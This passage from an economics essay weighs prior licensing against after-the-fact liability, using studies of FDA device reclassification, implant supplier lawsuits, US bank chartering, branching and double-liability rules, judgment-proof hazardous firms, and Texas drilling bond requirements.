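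Fiedler's other criticisms still apply. He argued that the Class III devices the FDA chose to move were very different from those it kept there, so the results probably don't carry over to the rest of the class. Rogers accepts that the estimates hold only for the lower-risk devices within each class. Fiedler also questioned the estimate of benefits to society, which counts 20% of the market value of new patents and does not clearly allow for the cost of the research behind them. The 2025 version keeps the 20%, so its estimate of $53 million a year in benefits per reclassified device type deserves little weight.

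### Lawsuits in place of review

Rogers attributes the safety gains to liability. Until 1996, most courts held that FDA clearance protected the maker of a Class II device from many injury lawsuits under state law. Makers of Class I devices had no such protection. A company whose product moved to Class I therefore no longer had to satisfy a reviewer, but it could expect to pay more if the product hurt someone. A move from Class III to Class II left the protection in place, which would explain why injuries did not fall for those devices.

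If this is right, safety should improve more at firms with assets to lose than at judgment-proof ones, and the data fit that prediction. Among the largest third of firms, the chance of at least one safety-related patent rose by more than 150%, while smaller firms responded less and had smaller reductions in serious injuries. However, Rogers had asset data only for publicly traded companies, so even the "small" firms were public, and the comparison excludes the privately held start-ups that lighter review helped to bring in.

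In 2015, the FDA moved more than 200 device types from Class II to Class I, most of which already lacked protection from lawsuits. More new firms entered than in the 1990s, but injuries and recalls did not detectably change. This supports the liability explanation and suggests that the review itself had done little for safety for these low-risk products.

For devices moved in the 1990s, some of the extra exposure to lawsuits may have come from the Supreme Court rather than from reclassification. The Court's 1996 decision in *Medtronic v. Lohr* weakened protection against lawsuits for Class II devices in general, including those that the FDA left in Class II. Liability could still have made the reclassified devices safer, but the FDA's decision would deserve less of the credit.

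Evidence from lawsuits also suggests that liability improves safety. *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation* (Galasso and Luo, 2024) followed 45 leading device companies from 1995 to 2020. While a company was defending a major group of lawsuits, which took about seven years on average, it was about 40% less likely to submit a new device in the same product category. Submissions recovered soon after the lawsuits ended, and other product categories were unaffected. Devices introduced during or after the lawsuits were less likely than earlier ones to be involved in deaths and injuries. These were large companies that could survive seven years in court, so the study doesn't show what would happen to a start-up with one product.

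Liability and licensing also affect each other. In 2008, the Supreme Court ruled in *Riegel v. Medtronic* that full FDA approval of a device blocks many injury claims under state law. Lawsuits over fully approved devices then dropped. For those devices, American law relies more on FDA review and less on the courts.

### When patients sued the supplier

Liability worked much less well for implants in the early 1990s. Vitek, the leading American maker of jaw implants, went bankrupt in 1990 after its product began to break apart in patients. Patients then sued DuPont, which had supplied a polymer for the implants and had plenty of money. Galasso and Luo (2019), in *When does product liability risk chill innovation?*, count 651 lawsuits. Each implant contained about five cents' worth of the polymer, and DuPont had earned only a few thousand dollars from it in total. DuPont won every case that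 went to trial, but its defense took ten years and cost more than $40 million.

DuPont responded by refusing to sell materials for permanent implants. Dow Chemical and Dow Corning stopped in 1992, after similar lawsuits over silicone breast implants. In one survey, about 60% of suppliers were unwilling to sell to implant makers. Some remaining suppliers wanted proof that a customer had enough insurance and assets to cover them if patients sued, which is easier for a large company to provide.

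Patenting in implants fell by 36% relative to other medical devices. That figure leaves out jaw and breast implants, so it measures harm to companies whose products had not caused the lawsuits. The decline affected firms of all sizes. Patenting fell less among foreign implant makers, which could more easily buy from suppliers outside the United States. The suppliers' research on polymers did not suffer, because implants were a tiny part of their sales.

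Vitek's bankruptcy passed the cost of the lawsuits to a supplier, whose response cut off polymer to careful and careless implant makers alike. In 1998, Congress protected suppliers that took no part in designing or making the implant, and implant patenting gradually recovered four to five years later. Galasso and Luo suggest that AI and robotics could face the same problem, since many firms in those fields are start-ups that might go bankrupt and leave a large supplier to be sued.

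### Mature devices and new ones

Liability seems to replace prior review best when a type of product has been in use for a long time. When a kind of device is first sold, nobody knows all the ways it can fail, so testing before sale reveals a lot, and companies have trouble knowing which precautions to take. Decades later, engineers have seen most of the failures and written standards to prevent them.

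Rogers tested this by relating the safety effect of each move to the device type's age, counted from its first clinical study, patent or FDA submission. Rogers measured safety as the share of adverse-event reports that were serious. Older devices did better after reclassification. The estimated effect changed from harmful to beneficial at about 30 years for moves from Class III to Class II, and at about 63 years for moves from Class II to Class I. The 30-year threshold is rough at best, because it rests on only 25 device types. By Rogers's count, more than 80% of current Class III device types are over 30 years old.

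These findings don't cover radically new devices. Every device type in the study was established before the FDA relaxed its review, and the agency chose which types to move partly by how safe their records looked. In 1998, for example, one criterion for moving a device to Class I was that it had no reported deaths in prior years. The study is therefore no evidence that lawsuits could replace review for a product whose dangers are still unknown.

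Stern (2017), in *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty*, found that the first firms to introduce new high-risk devices waited 34% longer for approval than the firms that followed them, or 7.2 months. With drugs, by contrast, the first for a disease tends to get faster approval than later ones. The delay for devices adds at least 7% to the cost of bringing one to market. Small firms were less likely to go first, as one would expect if they find the delay harder to finance.

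The novelty of the technology had little to do with the wait. Approval was much faster once the FDA had published guidelines on the evidence it wanted, so part of the pioneer's burden seems to be working out with the regulator what the tests should be, which later applicants can then reuse. If so, regulators could help small firms go first, without lowering safety standards, by publishing their requirements early. That would be hardest for the newest products, because the regulator may not yet know what evidence to require.

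## Banks under charter rules, branching limits and shareholder liability

The FDA licenses products, whereas bank regulators license companies. An American bank needs a charter, or official permission to operate, from the federal government or a state. Legislatures have also limited where banks could open offices and decided how much shareholders owed when a bank failed. Because states set many of these rules separately, similar banks often operated under different ones, and economists have compared what happened to them. Safety is also easier to measure in banking than in medicine, because a bank that takes too much risk tends to write off bad loans or fail.

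The number of American banks rose from 506 in 1834 to 30,812 in 1921, then fell to 14,146 in 1934, according to the Mercatus Center's *Bank Instability Concerns Asset Risk and Leverage Rather Than Size*. The number stayed near that level until 1983 and had dropped to 4,377 by 2020. Mercatus attributes much of the rise before 1921 to lower requirements for capital, the owners' own money in the bank, which absorbs losses before depositors lose anything. These totals suggest that easy entry brought in many fragile banks, but the Depression would have closed many banks under any rules.

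### Why a valuable charter can make a bank cautious

In 1990, the economist Michael Keeley argued that limits on competition can make banks safer. A bank with few rivals has a valuable charter because it can expect good profits for many years, and its owners lose those profits if it fails. More competition reduces the charter's value, so the owners have less to lose. *Once Upon a Time in the Banking Sector* (Liberty Street Economics, 2019) explains that depositors and others bear part of the losses when a bank fails. Owners with little at stake may therefore take risks that are bad for everyone else.

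Suppose a bank's owners have put in $5 million of capital. Safe loans would earn them $1 million this year. Risky loans have a 90% chance of earning $3 million and a 10% chance of ruining the bank. The risky loans earn $2.7 million on average, before counting what the owners lose in a failure.

If the bank is the only one in town, its charter might be worth $20 million. Failure would then cost the owners $25 million, so a 10% chance of failure has an expected cost of $2.5 million. The risky loans are worth only $0.2 million to them, so they make the safe ones. If a rival opens and the charter's value falls to $10 million, the expected cost of failure drops to $1.5 million. The risky loans are now worth $1.2 million, so the owners make those instead. With these figures, they choose the risky loans whenever failure would cost them less than $17 million.

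If Keeley is right, a licensing system could make existing firms more careful by making licenses scarce, even if it never turned away a bad applicant. Customers would pay for that caution through more expensive loans.

Other economists have argued that competition makes banks safer. Boyd and De Nicolo pointed out in 2005 that a bank without rivals charges higher interest on loans, which can push its borrowers into riskier projects. Both effects could operate at once, so evidence is needed to tell whether competition makes banks safer overall.

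### Towns just above and below 6,000 people

*The Effects of Banking Competition on Growth and Financial Stability* (Carlson, Correia and Luck, 2022) studies national (federally chartered) banks in the late nineteenth century. There was no deposit insurance and no central bank to rescue a failing bank. Each national bank could have only one office, so most towns were separate markets.

The founders of a national bank had to put up at least $50,000 of capital in a town of up to 6,000 people, and at least $100,000 in a town with between 6,000 and 50,000. The 6,000 cutoff seems to have been a political compromise. More than two-thirds of new banks opened with exactly the minimum, which suggests that many founders would have preferred to put in less.

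The nineteenth-century capital rule set only the minimum sum a bank needed to open. After that, the bank could take in as many deposits as people would trust it with. Modern capital requirements usually rise with the size of a bank's loans, so they cushion it against losses, but the older rule worked mainly as a barrier to entry. Some officials liked it for that reason. In 1876, the federal official in charge of national banks opposed lowering the minimum, arguing that small new banks in large cities would weaken the existing ones and make them all less profitable.

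The law based the capital needed to open a national bank on the town's population in the most recent census. Charlotte, North Carolina, grew from 4,473 people in 1870 to 7,094 in 1880, passing the 6,000 threshold, so the requirement there doubled when the 1880 census came out. Banks already in Charlotte did not have to raise more capital. If they then behaved differently from banks in towns that stayed below 6,000, the cause could not be a change in their own capital requirement.

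It could, however, be Charlotte's rapid growth. Carlson and colleagues dealt with this by using a discontinuity design, which compares cases just on either side of an arbitrary line. A town of 6,100 people should differ little from one of 5,900 except in the rule that applies to it. They fitted one line to the towns below 6,000 and another to the towns above, and measured the gap where the two lines met the cutoff:

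y = a + bD + c(P − 6,000) + dD(P − 6,000)

Here y is an outcome such as the growth of a bank's lending, P is the town's population, and D is 1 for towns above 6,000 and 0 for the rest. The terms with c and d allow for ordinary differences between smaller and larger towns, and b is the sudden jump at the cutoff. The study covered about 1,700 towns after the censuses of 1870, 1880 and 1890. Towns within 1,000 people of the cutoff were similar in their number of banks, railroad connections and past growth in lending. The effect on entry disappeared when the researchers moved the cutoff to other populations as a test.

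Over the decade after a census, towns just above the line gained 0.21 to 0.27 fewer national banks each than towns just below it, or roughly one fewer for every four towns. This difference is large because more than 95% of the towns had only one or two national banks. State-chartered banks, which often needed less capital, did not make up the difference.

Existing banks above the line also increased their lending by 12 to 15 percentage points less over the decade than those below it, when average growth was about 27%. The difference was at least as large in towns where no new bank opened, and it appeared soon after the census. Apparently the threat of a rival alone made banks lend more, perhaps to leave less business for a newcomer. Farm output per person was also lower in counties with towns above the line, so the protection hurt the local economy.

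The protected banks were safer. They had more capital relative to their loans and were less likely to hold much property seized from borrowers. They were also about 8 percentage points less likely to fail within the decade. The direction of that last effect is more believable than its exact size, which is doubtful. Only about 4% of banks in the whole sample failed, so a fall of 8 points requires an unusually high failure rate just below the cutoff. A 2019 draft estimated 5 points.

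Calef, Chzhen and colleagues (2023), in *A Comment on "The Effects of Banking Competition on Growth and Financial Stability"*, reran the analysis and reproduced almost all of it. Most of the lending results and some of those on the local economy lost statistical significance when the team dropped the top and bottom 1% of values. The result on entry weakened when they added controls for growth in farming and manufacturing, although this also shrank the sample considerably. They reproduced the result on failures exactly but did not run the same tests on it.

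These findings support Keeley, and they mainly show adaptation. The banks were already open when the census came out, and they became more or less cautious depending on how easily a rival could enter. The study doesn't show whether the banks the rule kept out would have been worse than the ones it protected. It also can't fully separate the effect of the number of rivals from the effect of their size, because a newcomer above the line needed twice as much capital.

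Some AI laws also set a threshold, applying only above a certain level of computing power or revenue. But in the bank study, the heavier requirement fell only on newcomers and protected existing banks. A threshold that burdens the largest firms would presumably have a different effect.

### Better banks grew when states let them open branches

For most of the twentieth century, state laws also restricted how far an existing bank could expand. In 1975, only 14 states let a bank open branches throughout the state, and 12 banned branches altogether. Until 1982, a Pennsylvania bank could open branches only in its home county and the counties next to it. Supporters of these limits feared concentrated financial power. In 1939, the secretary of the Independent Bankers Association told Congress that branch banking would be "monopolistic, undemocratic and with tinges of fascism." The limits also protected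 weak banks from better ones. States with many small, thinly capitalized banks had given the most support to a 1927 law that let states restrict the branches of national banks.

Most of the remaining states lifted their branching limits at different times between 1975 and the early 1990s. Jayaratne and Strahan (1997), in *The Benefits of Branching Deregulation*, used the differences in timing to separate the effect of branching from nationwide booms and recessions. In Pennsylvania, for example, loan losses rose by about 0.3 percentage points after the state changed its law in 1982, compared with 0.7 points over the same period in states that did not change their laws. Loan losses fell relative to the comparison states in 31 of the 33 states that lifted their limits. They estimated that statewide branching cut yearly losses from 1.2% of loans to 0.6%. Banks' operating costs and the interest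 that borrowers paid also fell slightly.

They then tested whether better banks had gained market share. In each state, they ranked banking companies by profitability in the year before the change and selected the top ones that together held about half of the state's bank assets. This group's share rose from 51.3% to 59.8% over six years. In the six years before the change, the equivalent group's share had risen only from 49.9% to 51.7%, which could have been chance. High profits can come from taking more risk, but banks with fewer loan losses also grew faster once branching was legal.

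This is unusually direct evidence of selection. The old law had stopped good banks from growing, and when it ended, they took business from worse ones. Jayaratne and Strahan attribute much of the improvement to this shift.

A rough calculation suggests that selection explains less of the fall in loan losses than that. If the high-profit group had no loan losses, which is the assumption most favorable to selection, the other banks, with 48.7% of the market, would need a loss rate of about 2.5% to produce the original average of 1.2%. Moving 8.5% of the market from the worse group to the better one would then lower the average by about 0.2 percentage points (0.085 × 2.5). The estimated fall was 0.6 points, so the shift between the two groups can explain at most about a third of it, although shifts among the banks within each group could add something.

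Much of the rest was probably adaptation. Jayaratne and Strahan could not rule out that managers worked harder once their banks became easier to take over. Hubbard and Palia found that chief executives lost their jobs more often after states let in out-of-state banks, and that their pay depended more on results. Economies of scale are a less likely explanation, because large banks improved more than small ones. Banks also do not seem to have switched to safer lending, since credit card and commercial loans did not decline.

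A low capital requirement let in new banks of any quality, while ending branching limits mostly helped existing banks expand, and the good ones had more to gain. This difference may explain why studies found that branching made banks better but that competition made nineteenth-century banks fail more often. Branching also let a bank spread its loans over a larger area, so a bad harvest or factory closure in one town did less damage. The findings also use different measures, loan losses for branching and failures for competition. Jayaratne and Strahan cite Keeley's evidence that banks took more risk as barriers to entry fell, so the better banks may have grown while banks in general became less cautious.

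Banking also became more concentrated as branching limits were removed. In 1997, Jayaratne and Strahan reported that concentration had risen in states and nationally but had hardly changed in local markets, where most customers choose a bank. That year, a federal law allowing banks to open branches across state lines took full effect. The economists Dean Corbae and Pablo D'Erasmo later calculated that the four largest banks' share of insured deposits rose from 15% in 1984 to 44% in 2018. They explain much of the rise with a model in which removing branching limits makes it cheaper for a bank to expand. A system of better banks can still be more dangerous in one respect, because the failure of a bank with a tenth of the country's deposits would do far more harm than the failure of a small one.

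### Why almost nobody opened a bank after 2008

From 1976 to 2009, founders opened an average of more than 130 new American banks a year, and nearly 300 in some years. From 2010 to 2015, they opened four in total. Congress and regulators had tightened many banking rules after the 2008 financial crisis. In 2009, for example, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) began requiring new banks to stick to their approved business plans for seven years instead of three. Some politicians and bankers therefore blamed regulation for the lack of new banks.

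Adams and Gramlich (2014), in *Where Are All the New Banks?*, suspected that low interest rates and a weak economy were at least as important. An established bank still collects interest on loans it made when rates were higher. A new bank has no old loans, and on average it lends more than a fifth of its assets to other banks for very short periods, so its income closely follows current interest rates. Between 1984 and 2013, the correlation between short-term rates and the typical interest margin was 0.92 for new banks and 0.27 for large established ones.

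Adams and Gramlich related the opening of banks in each county and year to interest rates, population, income and other local conditions. They also included a separate term for each major change in banking law, such as the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, which takes effect in the model from the year of the change onward. They then used the model to predict what would have happened under conditions that never occurred:

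| Economic conditions | Changes since 2010 | Predicted new banks a year | Fall from 2006 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 | Left out | 136 | none |
| 2013 | Left out | 34 | 75% |
| 2006 | Included | 9 | 94% |

The model implies that the weak economy and low interest rates would have prevented about 75% of openings even without new regulation. Most other versions of the model gave estimates between 61% and 86%.

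The changes since 2010 would have prevented 94% of openings by themselves, so it doesn't follow that regulation caused only the remaining 25%. The 94% and the economy's 75% add up to more than 100% because either cause could be enough to deter the same founder. If 25% of founders would have gone ahead despite the economy, and 6% of those despite everything else, about two of the 136 new banks a year would remain.

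The 94% covers everything that changed around 2010 and that the model doesn't otherwise measure, including investors' fear after the crisis and any special effect of interest rates near zero. It therefore doesn't isolate the effect of regulation either. Adams and Gramlich conclude that regulation alone could have caused anywhere from none of the fall to 93% of it. They worked at the Federal Reserve Board, itself a bank regulator, but they don't rule out regulation as a cause.

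They also point out that existing banks expanded into fewer new markets after the crisis. General rules on capital or mortgages could explain that, but rules that applied only to new banks, such as the FDIC's seven-year period, can't.

Later years offer a rough test of the model. In 2016, the FDIC went back to a three-year period for new banks, and by 2023 short-term interest rates had risen above 5%. Yet fewer than twenty new banks opened each year from 2016 to 2024. Low interest rates therefore look less important than they did in 2014. Regulation may have mattered more, but founders may also have stayed away because a new bank now needs costly software and has to compete with large banks' apps.

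Capital is still a much bigger barrier than paperwork. Adams and Gramlich report that the typical state charged $3,000 to file an application but required $1.5 million in initial capital. New York indicated that a bank in New York City might need more than $30 million.

A shortage of new firms can change an industry even if nothing drives out the old ones. McCord and Prescott found that the total number of banks had recently fallen mainly because so few new ones opened. Banks had always merged and failed, but new banks had previously replaced many of them. These findings don't show whether banking became safer as a result, since Adams and Gramlich studied entry, not failures.

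### When shareholders had to pay twice

For more than a century, most American bank shareholders had double liability. If a bank failed, the owner of a share with a face value of $100 could lose the share and have to pay up to another $100 toward the bank's debts. Under single liability, the rule for most companies today, shareholders can lose only what they have invested. Senator John Sherman, who helped design the national banking system in the 1860s, said double liability was meant to keep owners and directors out of hazardous business.

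In the example of the bank with $5 million of capital, double liability means the owners may have to pay up to $5 million more if the bank fails. With a charter worth $10 million, this raises their loss in a failure from $15 million to $20 million. The risky loans are then worth only $0.7 million to them, so they choose the safe ones instead.

In *Shareholder Liability and Bank Failure* (2021), Aldunate, Jenter and colleagues tested whether double liability worked in practice during the Great Depression. National banks had double liability everywhere, but a few states let state-chartered banks have single liability. The researchers compared state-chartered banks in six of those states, including New Jersey and Missouri, with state-chartered banks of similar size in neighboring states that had double liability, about 4,200 banks in all. They matched only areas in the same Federal Reserve district,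 because the regional Reserve Banks responded to the Depression differently.

Banks with single liability were 29% more likely than banks with double liability to get into serious trouble, which includes closing permanently or temporarily, selling out to another bank, and raising emergency capital. If 20 in every 100 banks with double liability had been in trouble, about 26 in every 100 with single liability would have been. The gap was 20% for permanent closures and 69% for sales. The larger figure depends on treating a sale as a sign of distress, which is common in research on the Depression but will be wrong for some banks.

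The law might have attracted different banks instead of changing how they behaved. A founder in New Jersey could choose between a state charter with single liability and a national charter with double liability. Founders who wanted to take risks had a reason to choose the state charter, whereas cautious ones might have wanted a national charter to reassure depositors. State banks in New Jersey would then have been riskier from the start, even if single liability did not change how any bank behaved.

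Aldunate and colleagues used national banks to check for differences between places. If New Jersey had simply had a worse Depression than its neighbors, its national banks should have failed more often too. The gap between state banks persisted even after the researchers selected areas where national banks had similar failure rates and subtracted any remaining difference in those rates.

That comparison alone does not rule out sorting, because sorting would also have made New Jersey's national banks unusually safe. Aldunate and colleagues separately tested whether banks' choice between state and national charters could explain the result, and concluded that it did not. Bank accounts from 1928, before the Depression, also support this conclusion, since banks with single liability had no more debt and no less cash than those with double liability. If the law had attracted reckless owners, some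 sign of it would probably have appeared by then, although accounts from the 1920s reveal little about loan quality.

The result therefore points to adaptation more than selection. Banks that looked alike in 1928 fared differently once the Depression began. Owners with single liability may already have been making loans that were riskier than the accounts showed, or they may have gambled after their first losses, when they had little left to lose. Depositors may also have trusted these banks less and withdrawn their money sooner.

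Double liability is useful for studying incentives because shareholders paid the extra money only after a bank had failed. Higher capital makes owners more careful and also absorbs losses, so its two effects are hard to separate. Double liability did not absorb losses before a failure, so any reduction in failures has to come from how owners, managers or depositors behaved. It also made shareholders pay with their own money, which ordinary liability cannot do when a firm is too small to pay for the harm it causes.

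Earlier studies had mixed results. Grossman found in 2001 that states with single liability had more bank failures in normal times but fewer in crises, including in 1930. Mitchener found no clear relationship between liability rules and bank failures from 1929 to 1933. Both used state or county totals. Aldunate and colleagues followed individual, more closely matched banks, so their result deserves more weight, but it comes from one exceptionally severe crisis.

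Double liability did not cancel the effect of competition. All the national banks in towns near the population cutoff of 6,000 had it, but they still seem to have failed more often where rivals could enter cheaply.

States and Congress began to abandon double liability soon after 1933. The rule had become unpopular because many shareholders were billed for failed banks when they were already short of money, and many of them had played no part in running the bank. The new system of deposit insurance and closer government supervision also seemed to make the rule unnecessary. The legal scholars Jonathan Macey and Geoffrey Miller argued in 1992 that abandoning double liability was a mistake. Deposit insurance protects customers when a bank fails, but it also gives them less reason to avoid a reckless one.

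## Oil drillers and hazardous manufacturers that cannot pay for the harm they cause

Shareholders outside banking have rarely faced double liability, so firms that cannot pay for the harm they cause keep the cost advantage that Shavell's analysis predicts. Studies of American manufacturers and Texas oil drillers have tested whether liability shifts dangerous work to firms with few assets.

A company with money can also arrange its finances so that it cannot pay for the harm it causes. *Strategic Judgment Proofing* (Che and Spier, 2008) describes how owners of large New York taxi fleets split them into many small companies with two or three cabs each. The owners also borrowed heavily against their medallions, the permits to operate a cab, which were worth about $275,000 each. As a result, people hurt in crashes could win in court and still collect almost nothing.

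Oil shippers made similar plans in 1990, when Congress was about to remove most limits on liability for spills. Some prepared to put each tanker in its own company. A Texas trader offered to own refiners' oil until delivery, for at least 10 cents a barrel. Van ’t Veld, Rausser and Simon (1997), in *The Judgment Proof Opportunity*, report that single-ship companies owned 29.6% of the ocean-going tankers trading in the United States in 1980 and 45.5% in 1991, although much of that rise may have come before the new law.

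### Small firms in industries that used carcinogens

Diseases that take decades to appear give companies the most time to avoid paying. In the early 1970s, American manufacturers' potential liability to workers harmed by toxic substances rose sharply. A large manufacturer could respond by leaving the dangerous step to a small separate company and buying the product from it. By the time workers fell ill, the small company might no longer exist. Hansmann and Kraakman, in *Toward Unlimited Shareholder Liability for Corporate Torts*, note that after a company dissolves, state law commonly holds its shareholders responsible for its debts for only three to five years.

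Alberini and Austin (1999) describe a well-known case in *Accidents Waiting to Happen*. In 1973, Allied Chemical moved production of the pesticide Kepone to a small company that two of its former employees owned and ran. Kepone dust soon covered the plant's floor, and fumes sometimes stopped traffic nearby. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) fined the small company $3.8 million, but by then it was worth only $32. Allied was careless too and discharged Kepone illegally.

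Ringleb and Wiggins (1990), in *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-term Hazards*, tested whether this was common. They studied how often small firms entered American industries between 1967 and 1980, and measured each industry's danger by how often its workers were exposed to proven or suspected carcinogens. Small firms entered the more dangerous industries at significantly higher rates after liability increased. According to Che and Spier, Ringleb and Wiggins attributed a 20% increase in the number of small corporations to large companies moving risky work outside the company.

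The evidence for that explanation is weaker than the evidence that small firms entered. The study did not report how many of the new firms were subsidiaries of larger ones. Van 't Veld and colleagues point out that independent firms with few assets would also have had a reason to enter, because they could undercut competitors with more to lose. The study also compared industries, so anything else that favored small firms in industries where carcinogens were common could look like an effect of liability.

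Later studies disagree about whether large companies gave up dangerous work. Barney, Edwards and Ringleb used the same data in 1992 and found more direct evidence that they did. Brooks found in 2002 that oil companies responded to greater liability by bringing more stages of their business in-house. An oil company may prefer to control the ships itself if it expects victims to sue it anyway.

### Chemical spills under strict liability

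Spills are easier than cancers to connect to a particular liability rule, because they happen suddenly and companies must report them. Under strict liability, a polluter must pay to clean up a hazardous waste site even if it was careful. The number of states with this rule rose from 27 in 1987 to 40 in 1995. The other states generally required proof of negligence. Federal law already imposed strict liability at the worst sites, so the state laws mainly extended it to other sites.

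Alberini and Austin (1998), in *Strict Liability as a Deterrent in Toxic Waste Management*, used EPA records of spills from 1987 to 1995, including 12,662 acid spills. The records rarely identified the company, so they related the number of spills in each state to the state's numbers of small plants, defined as those with fewer than 20 employees, and larger plants. The small plants made up about two-thirds of all plants but produced about 2% of manufacturers' shipments by value.

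In states with strict liability, 1% more small plants went with roughly 1.1% more acid spills, while the number of larger plants made no clear difference. In states with negligence rules, acid spills rose with the number of larger plants instead. The number of small plants predicted chlorine spills only under strict liability. The paper also reports a significant difference between the two rules for ammonia, but its test statistic was 3.43, below the 5.99 needed for significance. Spills of chlorinated solvents differed little between the two groups of states.

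However, the number of small plants hardly changed. Their share of all plants rose only from 67% to 70% during the study and was about the same under both rules. If dangerous work moved, it probably went largely to small firms that already existed. The data also cannot rule out that small firms under strict liability took less care than others.

A small plant can also belong to a larger company, so counts of small plants are an imperfect guide to how dangerous small firms are. RAND's *Are Small Businesses Riskier Than Larger Ones?* found that in manufacturing workplaces with fewer than 20 employees, the yearly death rate was 3.4 per 100,000 workers when the workplace was the whole firm and 21.7 when it belonged to a firm with 20 to 49 employees.

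States with strict liability also had 30% to 70% more spills than expected from their industries. Alberini and Austin later found that states with many past spills and injuries were more likely to adopt strict liability, so the difference doesn't show that the rule caused more spills. To account for this, they estimated each state's chance of having strict liability from its past spills, education levels and other characteristics, then used that estimate in place of the actual law. With this adjustment, strict liability appeared to reduce injuries from spills.

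This correction is open to doubt, because a state with many past spills is likely to have more injuries later whatever its law. A simpler method, which allowed for permanent differences between states, still gave an estimate of about 40% more injuries under strict liability. The published version of the study, *Accidents Waiting to Happen* (2002), concludes that strict liability made releases rarer and less severe overall, but that smaller firms were associated with more releases where it applied. If both findings are right, liability made these industries safer on average, but more of the remaining danger came from companies that could not pay for the harm.

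### How much safer large firms would have to be

Van ’t Veld and colleagues modeled liability for firms that compete on price and can walk away from any damage that exceeds their value. If large firms have no advantage in production or accident prevention, only the smallest firms survive. Large firms can win if they are sufficiently better at preventing accidents, and van ’t Veld and colleagues calculated how much better would be enough.

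Suppose each plant is worth $1 million and any accident causes $10 million in damage. A company with one plant loses that plant and pays nothing more. A company with 20 plants is worth $20 million, so it has to pay the full $10 million.

| Company | Yearly chance of an accident at each plant | Company's loss from an accident | Expected yearly cost per plant |
|---|---|---|---|
| One plant | 1% | $1 million | $10,000 |
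| 20 plants, equally safe | 1% | $10 million | $100,000 |
| 20 plants, 10 times as safe | 0.1% | $10 million | $10,000 |
| 20 plants, 20 times as safe | 0.05% | $10 million | $5,000 |

If its plants are no safer, the large company has to charge more to cover an extra $90,000 per plant. It breaks even when its plants are ten times as safe, assuming it spends no more on safety per plant.

The general condition is

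(∂q/∂k)(k/q) ≤ −1

where k is the firm's size and q is its accident rate per unit of output, for a given amount of safety spending per unit. When a firm grows by 1%, its accident rate must fall by at least about 1%, so that its total number of accidents does not rise. A company with 20 plants would need an accident rate per plant no more than a twentieth of a one-plant company's. As the example shows, large firms can sometimes win with a smaller advantage. But if the condition holds at every size, liability favors large firms whatever the size of the accidents.

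In that case, the model implies that liability always makes society better off, as long as the industry stays competitive. If the condition fails, liability may still help, but it may also let small firms replace larger ones that were safer or cheaper to run. The result can then depend on small changes in accident damage. For example, if large accidents became slightly more likely, an industry of large firms could become one with only the smallest.

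The available injury data do not settle whether any real industry meets the condition. In 1994, American workplaces with 1 to 10 employees had 3.3 nonfatal injuries per 100 full-time workers. The rate was highest, at 9.9, in workplaces with 50 to 249 employees, and was 8.2 in those with 1,000 or more. An older study of primary metals found that workplaces with 50 to 99 employees had almost 20 times the injury rate of those with at least 2,500, while the condition would require a ratio of about 25. These figures do not adjust for differences in safety spending, and everyday injuries may be a poor guide to rare disasters.

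### Texas drillers that had to prove they could pay

Texas had thousands of oil and gas drillers around 2000, and many were tiny. The smallest fifth each earned less than about $27,000 a year from production, in 2010 dollars, while the largest fifth each earned more than about $1 million. A small driller could go out of business and leave its wells unplugged. These orphan wells can leak into groundwater.

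In June 2001, the Texas legislature passed a law requiring every driller to have a bond or insurance. With a bond, another company promises to pay up to a set amount if the driller does not. According to the American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019), insurers base their prices on a driller's safety record and its ability to cover environmental costs.

*Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (Boomhower, 2019) compares drillers that became subject to the rule in different months. The rule first applied to each driller when it renewed its yearly license, between March 2002 and February 2003. The state regulator had assigned the renewal months, and drillers could not change them. In September 2002, for example, a driller that had renewed in April already needed a bond, but one due to renew in January did not. Both faced the same oil prices, and drillers with different renewal months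 were similar in size, so the bond was the likely reason for any difference in their output.

The *Online Appendix for "Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow"* gives yearly exit rates for drillers that were producing before 1997. Each year runs from March to February.

| Size of driller | Left in 2001 | Left in 2002 | Left in 2003 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest fifth | 16.5% | 28.3% | 8.4% |
| Second fifth | 9.9% | 22.1% | 6.6% |
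| Middle fifth | 8.2% | 13.5% | 5.3% |
| Fourth fifth | 6.4% | 9.2% | 4.7% |
| Largest fifth | 7.0% | 7.1% | 4.3% |

Small drillers accounted for most of the additional exits, and the exit rate among the largest fifth of drillers hardly changed. In Boomhower's main estimates, the rule raised the overall exit rate by 5 to 7 percentage points, from a base of about 10%. A comparison with Louisiana gave an increase of 7.5 points, so a nationwide shock to the oil industry does not explain the rise.

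Output among the smallest 80% of drillers fell by about 5% when the rule began to apply to them. License renewals in the surrounding years had no measurable effect on output. Many drillers also gave up leases, the rights to produce oil or gas on particular sites. Among the smallest 60% of drillers, 15.6% of leases changed hands in the year the rule took effect, compared with 9.0% in the surrounding years. For their high-quality leases, the figures were 12.8% and 3.9%.

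Most of these transfers happened in the month of renewal or the two months before it. The figures exclude transfers between companies known to have related owners, so drillers were not just moving leases among their own companies. Most of the production went to larger firms with better environmental records. Some high-cost production stopped, and Boomhower suggests that its cost to society may have exceeded its value.

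Environmental damage fell too. Departing drillers left about 16 orphan wells a month before the rule and about three afterward. Violations of water protection rules fell by about 25% per lease overall and by 33% among the smallest 80% of drillers, with no meaningful change among the largest. Blowouts, which are uncontrolled releases of oil or gas from a well, fell by 69% per active drilling rig, or by 51% in the comparison with Louisiana. The blowout figures are the least certain, because blowouts are rare and Boomhower could not reliably match them to individual firms. Other Texas rule changes in 2001 and 2002 were mostly procedural and probably do not explain the improvement.

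This was partly because the drillers with the worst records tended to leave. Before the law, the smallest 80% of drillers broke the water rules about three times as often per lease as the industry average. Moving the departing drillers' leases to larger firms would have lowered the average even if no firm had changed its practices. The American Economic Association also credits better practices. Drillers had a reason to improve before their first renewal, since a cleaner record could mean a cheaper policy.

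### Insurance as a license

Texas drillers were liable for environmental damage both before and after 2001. Under liability alone, a driller with few assets and a bad record could stay in business and keep good leases. Once drillers also had to prove they could pay for damage, many of these firms left or sold leases to larger ones. The added requirement reversed the advantage that firms with few assets had under liability alone.

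When insurance is compulsory, insurers in effect license firms, and they can charge careful firms less than careless ones. A small driller with a good record may still pay more than a large one, because insurers also consider its assets. Texas had so many drillers that losing some of the smallest probably reduced competition very little, but an industry with only a few firms could become much more concentrated if it lost some of them.

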